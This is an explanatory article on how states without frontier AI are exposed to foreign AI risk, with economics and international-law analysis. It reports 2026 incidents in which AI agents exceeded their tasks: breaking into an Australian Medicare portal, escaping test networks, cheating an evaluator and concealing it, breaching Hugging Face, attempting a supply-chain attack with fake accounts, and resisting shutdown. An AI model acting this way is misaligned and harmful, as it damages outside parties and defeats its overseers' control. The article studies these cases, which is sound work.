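# Exposure of non-leading states to catastrophic risk from another country's frontier AI

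## How states that build no frontier AI are exposed to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through many steps without a person approving each one. A handful of companies in the United States and China build these systems. If a system fails badly, it may harm people in countries that did not help build it and whose governments have no authority over the company responsible.

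*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so last year's frontier model may no longer count. The countries at the frontier have changed much less. In data that run to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Using the looser category of "notable" models, *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) reports 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea in 2025.

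A leading state has companies that develop frontier AI and a government that can regulate them directly. In 2026 the leading states are the United States and, some months behind, China. Every other state is non-leading, whatever its size. A middle power is a non-leading state with enough wealth or diplomatic weight to influence others, such as Canada, Australia, Japan or the United Kingdom. An exposed state is a non-leading state considered as a possible victim. France and Canada are borderline cases because they have Mistral and Cohere, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) puts both companies below the frontier on estimated training compute. Britain is another, because Google DeepMind's head office in London gives it some influence over a leading laboratory, though the laboratory's parent company is American.

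In June 2026 the US government showed that a leading state can restrict who uses its companies' frontier AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable returned abroad only on 1 July. The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6 that month, a restriction it later lifted. No foreign government could have given either order. A foreign government can instead use market-access regulation, which sets the rules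 a company must meet to sell or offer a product in that government's jurisdiction.

Most of the reaction abroad concerned the loss of access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that June, observes that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence and rarely address shared catastrophic risk. A country that relies on a foreign model suffers when someone switches it off, but a country can also be harmed by a model it has never used. An order that bars foreigners from using a model does not protect them from that harm.

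### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. This can happen without anyone programming a bad goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, collecting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

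Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the term covers only severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes such cases more likely but is distinct from loss of control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. A misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a system would need the ability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting with enough access and permissions to do harm before control could fail on a large scale.

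Nobody can say with confidence how likely this is, so an exposed government has to form a view of a risk that even the developers cannot measure. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The findings point towards the danger but come largely from artificial laboratory settings, and a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might itself be irresponsible. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. The *International AI Safety Report*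 concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, but that judgement also predates the models of late 2026.

### Three routes of harm

The most direct route is an agent acting over the internet. A developer gives a model network access for a test or for internal deployment (use within the developer's own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model). The agent then gets into other people's computers, as happened several times in 2026. To do this, it needs a connection, some permissions or stolen credentials, and a weakness in the target computers. Their owner need not be a customer of the developer or have heard of the model. A hospital with an unpatched server is exposed in any country, and its government could eliminate the risk only by disconnecting the hospital from the internet.

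A released model can also cause harm, and a country's exposure depends on whether somebody misuses the model or the model fails. Misuse can harm a country that has not adopted any AI itself. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. The group had presented the job to the agent as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

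A developer can close an attacker's account on a commercial model but has no such control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, British and American government testing bodies examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It took over a simulated corporate network in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in general capability in the first part of 2026, and its *Leading AI companies* gives an October figure of six to seven months for cyber capability. A state worried about misuse therefore has some months to prepare after a dangerous ability appears at the frontier, if it learns of the ability right away.

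A released model that fails, by contrast, does harm where people use it. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that one fault can spread through all the applications that share a model. A government can keep a model out of its hospitals or require a fallback. But it cannot easily repair the model, because the developer sets its capabilities in training and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, every system built on top inherits them.

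States that build no frontier AI are also exposed to a worldwide loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct one or more AI systems and the effects spread to every country. A state with no AI industry and hardly any AI users would be as exposed as any other.

A country that banned foreign AI outright would protect itself against local failure but little else. It might even make itself an easier target, because its adversaries could attack with frontier models that its own defenders lacked. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this puts a state in a weak position.

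### Why the builder's sum differs from the world's

Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* lists externalities among the reasons AI companies may invest too little in safety, and notes that the harm may occur outside the country where developers built the system. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a project will bring 10 units of benefit to the builder's country and 20 to the rest of the world, but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units. If 4% of that loss falls on the builder's country, roughly the United States' share of the world's population, the expected net effect is a gain of 8 units for that country and a loss of 28 for the rest of the world.

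| Invented figures | At home | Abroad | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Loss if the failure happens | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss at 5% | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Net expected result | +8 | −28 | −20 |

The builder's country gains 8, so it goes ahead. Everyone else loses 28, even though they receive twice the builder's benefit, and the world as a whole is 20 worse off. No one in this example is malicious or has miscalculated. The builder's country would gain on balance at any probability of failure below 25%, but the world would gain only below 3%.

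The same gap distorts decisions about safety, which most actual disputes are about. Suppose that another round of testing would cost the builder 3 units and cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. The expected loss at home would fall by only 1.6, so a builder considering only its own interests should skip the tests. But the expected loss abroad would fall by 38.4. With the tests, the project would leave the world 17 better off instead of 20 worse off, and the builder would still gain 6.6. Exposed states may therefore not want the project stopped, only a precaution that costs much less than the losses it prevents but that the builder has no selfish reason to take.

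This calculation treats the probability as known, although for loss of control it is not. It adds gains and losses across people as if a unit were worth the same to everyone, and gives no extra weight to ruin. It assumes that the builder's government ignores foreigners, that no court will make it pay for their losses, and that foreigners cannot pay it to be careful. In the example, they could easily pay if they were able to agree on who pays and check that the tests took place. The calculation also assumes that nobody else will build the same thing if this builder stops. If a rival would go ahead at the same risk, stopping would not reduce the risk to the world.

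The 4% is the most disputable figure. If the failure killed everyone, 4% of the deaths would fall at home, but hardly any government would value its own population at only four times the benefit of one project. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work, as a "public cost" that threatens developer and rival alike. In the model, a state that fears this cost enough will pause out of self-interest. With the numbers above, the builder's country would call off the project at a 5% risk only if it put its own loss at more than 200, rather than 40. How far other states can leave the decision to leading states depends heavily on whether leading states see their own losses that way. The model has only two players, both superpowers, and the other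 states that would bear the public cost make no decisions in it.

### Standing, and what a state might ask for

A state has standing if it is entitled to make a claim and have it answered. Standing can be legal, moral or political, and a state may have one kind without the others. Legal standing requires a rule that one state can invoke against another. The obvious candidates are rules on transboundary harm, which is harm in one state from activity in another. These rules commonly require due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent the harm, which lawyers judge by a state's conduct rather than the result. Moral standing doesn't depend on a treaty or court. A state has it if the people it speaks for have a justified complaint about the risk, which the builder ought to answer even if nobody is able to raise it. Political standing depends on who actually gets a hearing. The American technology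 industry depends on memory chips made in South Korea, as Brookings notes, so Washington has a reason to listen to Seoul whether or not its complaint is justified. A poor state without such leverage may have a stronger moral claim and still get no reply.

A state exposed to another country's frontier AI can ask for transparency, verification or a veto, in order from the smallest demand to the largest. Transparency means that a developer or state discloses what models exist, what tests found and what has gone wrong. This helps even a government that cannot stop anything, because it can patch its systems or warn its hospitals, but it has to take the discloser's word. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a disclosure or safety claim is true. This may require access to the model, the records or the staff, so the builder gives up some secrecy. A veto would let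 outsiders block training, internal deployment or release.

An argument that supports one of these demands may not support another. In the invented example, the rest of the world loses on balance once the chance of failure exceeds about 2.1%, but the world including the builder still gains until the chance reaches 3%. Between those two thresholds, states using a veto in their own interest would block a project that does more good than harm. If each of some 190 states had its own veto, the one with the least to gain could block even more projects. Information and verification would not give states the power to block a project, but details of a dangerous capability may help anyone who wants to copy it.

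People disagree about whether exposure entitles a state to any of this. Some argue that international law already requires states to prevent such harm, and others that the right to life binds states beyond their borders. Others argue on moral grounds that whoever puts people at risk owes them a say. Opponents reply that exposure gives no right to oversee another state's AI. Still others think that asking for safety is the wrong strategy, whether or not the claim has merit.

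## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Until the middle of 2026, the evidence available to a government worried about another country's frontier AI came mainly from laboratory experiments. Companies and a government testing body then disclosed that agents being trained or tested had broken into, or tried to break into, computers belonging to outsiders, including the Australian government. No customer was using these agents at the time.

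### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was using an internal model to research public spending on medicines over the internet. The agent tried Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the transcript of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's September news conference in New York, *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked and tried other ways to get the information. It gained access to public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

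Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges the dates into a timeline. The timeline also shows that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

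| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 to 5 am (still 18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
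| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness is real, and the agency reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | By this date the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses the intrusion in New York, where it is still 23 September |

The disclosure came 97 days after the intrusion. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, since it found the case by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team then had the incident on record for at least 29 days before Australia was told. The last 14 days passed within the Australian government. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Albanese's own officials were also slow, but they accounted for less of the delay than OpenAI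 did.

OpenAI learned of the Australian case only after a much larger intrusion, into the company Hugging Face, came to light in July. Without the larger case, Australia might never have heard about its own. The government could learn of the intrusion only if OpenAI searched its records and reported what it found.

The damage was slight. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Albanese also reported no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network and no evidence that the intrusion had affected any individual. The information the model took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator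 after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had entered more than one Australian government website without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to an Australian parliamentary committee in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). By then Albanese was describing OpenAI as constructive and open. His government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator.

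### Whether the agent hacked the portal

Some security specialists doubted that the incident was a hack. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, an article for the news site The Record, Alexander Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the portal's code. The site had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also let any visitor in as a guest, and the site's code sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest entrance. On this reading, the agent went where the website directed it. The internal file names it saw may have been in publicly readable code, and the files it "wrote" may have been charts that the portal produced whenever a visitor asked for one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that he could not see why an AI agent reading a website was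 getting so much attention.

The government's wording also warranted caution. Albanese already wanted legislated AI standards. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that he disclosed the case on the day the UN Security Council met to discuss frontier AI risk. When a reporter asked whether the timing was meant to help his argument, he answered that the government had needed to establish the facts first.

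OpenAI's own email is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation. The company wrote it two weeks before the political row, to the people who would have to fix the problem, and had strong reason not to exaggerate. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Someone who only follows a link to a guest page does not do this, and the file was a test file rather than a chart. Services Australia's staff then confirmed that the weakness existed. The open guest entrance explains only why the agent needed no password.

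"Hack" is a fair word for what the agent did, although the portal was poorly secured. Some uncertainty remains because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when The Record's article appeared. ABC News reported in November that it was still unclear whether the intrusion had broken any Australian law. Offences of unauthorised access generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". A government inquiry recommended that Australia consider changing the law, and the government accepted the recommendation.

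The portal was probably one of several targets. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studied public records of web traffic and concluded that the same groups of agents had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a university library in New Mexico and an American data site in May and June. Martin notes that in these cases the agents used real attack techniques while working on ordinary data-gathering tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing and that the review would take months.

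### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company based in New York, runs a website where developers around the world store and share AI models. The fullest independent account of the breach of its systems comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. According to the page introducing the panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps.

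*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach for several days. OpenAI's report on the incident, covered in August in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), acknowledges that the company had already seen models escaping their closed test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the breach the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model that it never released. OpenAI at first treated the intrusion as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

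In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. But it considers another possibility more serious: that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, better cybersecurity may not be enough, because a capable agent could plan around it.

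Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this emphasis. They argue that the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected an existing remedy, holding companies liable. The warnings in late May support their argument, since a company that sees its agents escaping and carries on has made a decision that someone can be held responsible for. But there was also a technical failure, because the agents went beyond their task before oversight failed to stop them. An exposed state has reason to care about both failures and can't correct either from abroad.

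Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so the intrusion is weaker evidence of cross-border harm than the Medicare case. But it shows more about how AI agents behave, because the agents involved did more than those in the Medicare case, kept going for longer, and tried to hide some of what they did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online. This makes their conduct easier to excuse than that of agents that had to get past restrictions to go online, though it does not help the owners of the systems they entered. Anthropic identified three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts,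 and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan missed the fourth case, which dated from January, and the company found it only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says that it has notified everyone affected.

### A British government test that reached real people

In the last week of July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body in an exposed state, caused an incident of its own. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests frontier models, which the large laboratories provide under voluntary agreements, as Country News notes. In the exercise, several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the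 open internet, to see the most they can do. AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times. According to its figures, as quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in ten of those runs. They took 19 such actions in total, 17 of them by a single model. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a total of 43 runs with that model, a rate of about one in five. The other 79 runs included one case, which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

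The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. AISI (2026) reported in October that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how far Mythos 5's conduct can be excused on the grounds that an agent in an exercise might reasonably assume everyone it meets is part of it. The researchers rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran the model through it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack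 would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. The targets in the repeat runs were in fact simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct despite its bad reasoning, but the same reasoning had led it to a false conclusion in July. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

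AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after it noticed the activity, while Australia waited twelve weeks to hear from OpenAI. AISI's task was somewhat easier, because it was watching its own tests and did not have to search billions of old records. But the British government could find out quickly what a foreign company's model had done because it held the model and the logs itself.

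The same access made the British government responsible for the incident. AISI had chosen to leave the internet connected and the filters off, so the people Mythos 5 targeted had a complaint against the government as well as the San Francisco company that trained the model. A state that demands the right to test foreign models therefore takes on a duty to contain them. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests and has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

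### From intrusions to loss of control

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, before any of these cases became public. The Medicare intrusion was then less than two weeks old, and OpenAI had not yet told anyone about it. According to UN News' *'The science is here'*, the report finds that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, that evidence of violations is accumulating, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The report also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

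In the press release for the preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, goes further than the finding about instructions and states that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. The lack of a guarantee is not an estimate of risk. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will not crash, but engineers can use decades of accident records to estimate how rarely one does. No comparable record exists for highly autonomous agents, so the Panel's September brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

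The incidents of 2026 support the narrower finding much better than a forecast of catastrophe. Agents acted against outsiders without being told to, and in the Australian case they did it across a border. But no hospital lost its records and no essential service failed. AISI ended its tests, and OpenAI's agents did not keep control of what they had entered. None of the incidents was a loss of control in the severe sense used in the *International AI Safety Report*. A catastrophe would require agents to keep operating after people tried to stop them and to do damage that nobody could quickly repair, and none of these agents did either.

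Bengio argues that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment all came together at OpenAI that summer. A sceptic can reply that people created much of that environment by leaving connections open and safeguards off, and can reverse those choices. This is a sound argument about the agents of mid-2026, but the Panel says that halting their activity gives no assurance that people could halt a more capable agent that understood the safeguards and hid its actions better.

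Exposed states are badly placed to settle the matter because nearly all the evidence comes from other parties' records. The Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The known cases all involve American models, but that may depend more on which companies search their records and publish the results than on which models misbehave. The preliminary report also warns governments that they may lose the chance to act if they wait for conclusive evidence.

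## The view that international law already requires states to prevent such harm

No treaty on AI obliges the United States or China to protect people abroad from their companies' models. The case for a legal duty rests on customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. One such rule, the no-harm rule, requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other states. Custom binds a state even if it has signed no treaty on the subject. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, points out that the United States keeps its customary duties on climate harm after leaving the Paris Agreement. If the no-harm rule covers frontier AI, Australia can demand precautions from Washington as a right, and other states can do the same before they suffer an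 intrusion themselves.

### From smelter fumes to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may cause serious injury by fumes in another state's territory, or permit others to cause it, where clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada was held responsible for a company's smelter, and the United States might likewise be responsible for OpenAI's agent. The evidence in the Medicare case is also good, because OpenAI has admitted the intrusion, but the damage was slight and hardly a serious injury. A loss of control would be serious enough, but the *Trail Smelter* tribunal was dealing with damage that had gone on for years, so it did not have to decide what a state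 owes its neighbours over an accident that may never occur.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, dealt with a hidden danger in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed dozens of sailors. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the judgment: the state knew of the danger, and reasonable action could have prevented or reduced the harm. Control of the territory does not by itself prove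 knowledge, but the Court let Britain rely on inference because a victim can rarely collect direct evidence inside another state.

A government whose evidence is on a foreign company's servers has the same difficulty. The published timeline of the Medicare intrusion does not show whether or when the US government learned of it, and a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. *Corfu Channel* would apply more easily to a loss of control in which the US or Chinese government knew that an agent had escaped into foreign networks and said nothing. Other states could call that silence a breach with little new legal theory.

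Later decisions tied the rule more closely to the environment. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ confirmed that states must ensure that activities they control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. The opinion turned the principle of one arbitration into general law, but its wording does not obviously cover a statistics server. A worldwide loss of control over AI might well damage the environment, but few people would object to it mainly for that reason.

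In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that foreign companies planned on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and notify Argentina before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It also held that due diligence includes assessing the risk of such harm beforehand and monitoring private operators. Australia's complaint resembles Argentina's because it is mainly about late notice rather than damage, but Australia has no comparable treaty to rely on. The duty to assess is the useful part of the judgment for loss of control, because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

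*Harm Prevention under Customary International Law* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), by the Toronto law professor Jutta Brunnée, explains how the ICJ's unanimous July 2025 opinion on climate change removed several objections to a claim about a global risk. The Court rejected several states' argument that the duty to prevent harm did not extend to a cumulative, worldwide problem. It held that a failure to take appropriate action may be wrongful whether or not it causes harm, although earlier judgments had seemed to require harm for a breach. It also made precaution part of due diligence, so a state may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks" because the science is incomplete.

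A worldwide loss of control resembles climate change more than smelter fumes, and a remedy that began only after the harm would come too late. The UN Panel's finding that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems could well count as a plausible indication of risk. The opinion helps the Medicare case less. Australia would no longer lose merely because the damage was slight, but it would still have to show that running such agents carried a risk of significant harm.

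The Court also made the standard of care harder to evade. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) explains that courts now judge diligence objectively, that states must actively seek out the relevant science, and that states with greater capabilities must do more. The two leading states would therefore face the strictest duty, and neither could excuse itself by declining to test its companies' models. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", but Ridings's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) notes that it did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. The Court also derived that standard from scientific evidence it considered indisputable, and scientists have reached no comparable agreement about loss of control. A court can measure a government's climate efforts against the temperature goal and reporting rules in climate treaties.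 For AI it would find mainly voluntary codes, which may count as evidence of good practice but leave a government more room to argue that it did enough.

### What the 2001 articles would require

The most detailed statement of the rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. Pemmaraju, who led the final stage of the work, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the Commission put the subject on its agenda in 1978 and that the Assembly only took note of the finished articles. States never turned the articles into a treaty, so the articles are binding only where they restate customary international law.

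The articles cover lawful activities that may cause significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policy. Under its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which the articles cover because it could explode by accident, but not because someone could use the weapons in a war.

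Frontier AI does not fit this condition well. A data centre is physical, but an agent causes harm by sending instructions, and the Medicare intrusion had no physical consequences in any ordinary sense. If an agent out of control disabled a hospital's ventilators, the consequences would be physical, but a strict reader could still object that they did not come from a physical quality of the computing. The stockpile example also allows a broader reading. Misalignment is like the accidental explosion, because the danger comes from the thing itself, while a foreign hacker's misuse of a model is like the use of the weapons in war. On that reading, the articles would cover loss of control better than misuse.

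The definition of risk helps exposed states more. It includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and the Commission judged probability and magnitude together. A loss of control could therefore qualify even if it were unlikely, though a very low probability of lesser harm would not. To be "significant", harm must be more than detectable and have a real and measurable effect on something such as health, industry or property. The known damage in Australia probably falls short. But the definition covers harm that an activity might cause, and an agent that can run instructions on a government's server could have done worse there, so the mild outcome does not settle the question.

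Once the articles cover an activity, the state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. The greater the hazard, the more care is required. The International Law Commission traces this idea to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States sought compensation because Britain had let its shipyards supply warships to the Confederacy. The United States argued that a state's diligence should be proportionate to the danger and to the state's power. Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend laws that were too weak. On that reasoning, the United States could not defend itself against a claim about AI by arguing that no American statute let it act.

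Most of the articles concern procedure. Applied to AI, the main steps would look like this:

| Duty of the state where the activity takes place | Medicare intrusion | Possible loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Assess harm abroad before authorising the activity | Examine what a web-connected research agent might do to foreign systems | Assess a model before internal deployment as well as before release |
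| Notify states at risk and wait up to six months for their response | Australia is one of many countries whose websites the agent might visit | Every other state is at risk |
| Consult in good faith on request | Discuss network restrictions and a proper channel for reporting incidents | Discuss containment, testing and conditions for a pause |
| Share relevant information while the activity continues | Pass on news of the intrusion soon after the company finds it | Pass on test results and near misses |

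These duties fall on governments, so the US government would first have to make OpenAI report to it. Waiting six months for replies from some 190 governments would also be a heavy burden for an industry that releases new models every few months. The Commission foresaw part of this problem and allowed states to exchange information through an international organisation when a danger concerns many countries.

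The other states can't veto the activity during consultation. If talks fail, the developer's state may go ahead, provided that it takes their interests into account. Under the articles, both sides should weigh the degree of risk, the importance of the activity, the cost of prevention and how willing the states at risk are to pay part of that cost. A group of exposed states that offered to pay for extra testing would therefore have a stronger claim to it, although the developer's state must still provide the basic precautions itself.

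A state that has received no notification can also start the process. Under article 11, it can request notification by sending a documented explanation of why it reasonably believes an activity puts it at risk. The other state must then notify it or explain in writing why no notification is due. If that reply does not satisfy the state at risk, the two must consult, and the state at risk may ask for measures to reduce the danger and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity. The Commission required such a request to rest on more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Australia could attach OpenAI's emails and apology to its request. For loss of control, any exposed state could attach the UN Panel's reports and the British institute's study of Mythos 5, although none of these proves that a catastrophe is likely.

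Article 14 allows a government to withhold from the requesting state information vital to its own national security or to the protection of industrial secrets or intellectual property, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much as it can. For frontier AI, this exception could cover training methods, model weights and most knowledge of dangerous capabilities. A government would find it much harder to use the exception to withhold the fact that an agent had entered a foreign government's server. Exposed states might therefore receive prompt incident reports under the articles but little of the technical detail they would need to check a safety claim.

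### Where the argument could fail

The largest doubt is whether the customary rule extends beyond the environment. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, observes that the climate opinion did not settle this. Ridings leads the Commission's project on due diligence, which began in 2025. Verfassungsblog reads the opinion as treating due diligence only as a measure of how well a state performs some other duty. If so, an exposed state must first identify a duty to prevent the kind of harm that AI causes. *Corfu Channel* is the obvious candidate for the source of that duty, since it concerned ships and sailors. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, proposes a framework to it in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. In this framework, the no-harm rule is the broad foundation and environmental prevention is one application of it. But he also warns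 that environmental rules can be transplanted into general law "only through distortion".

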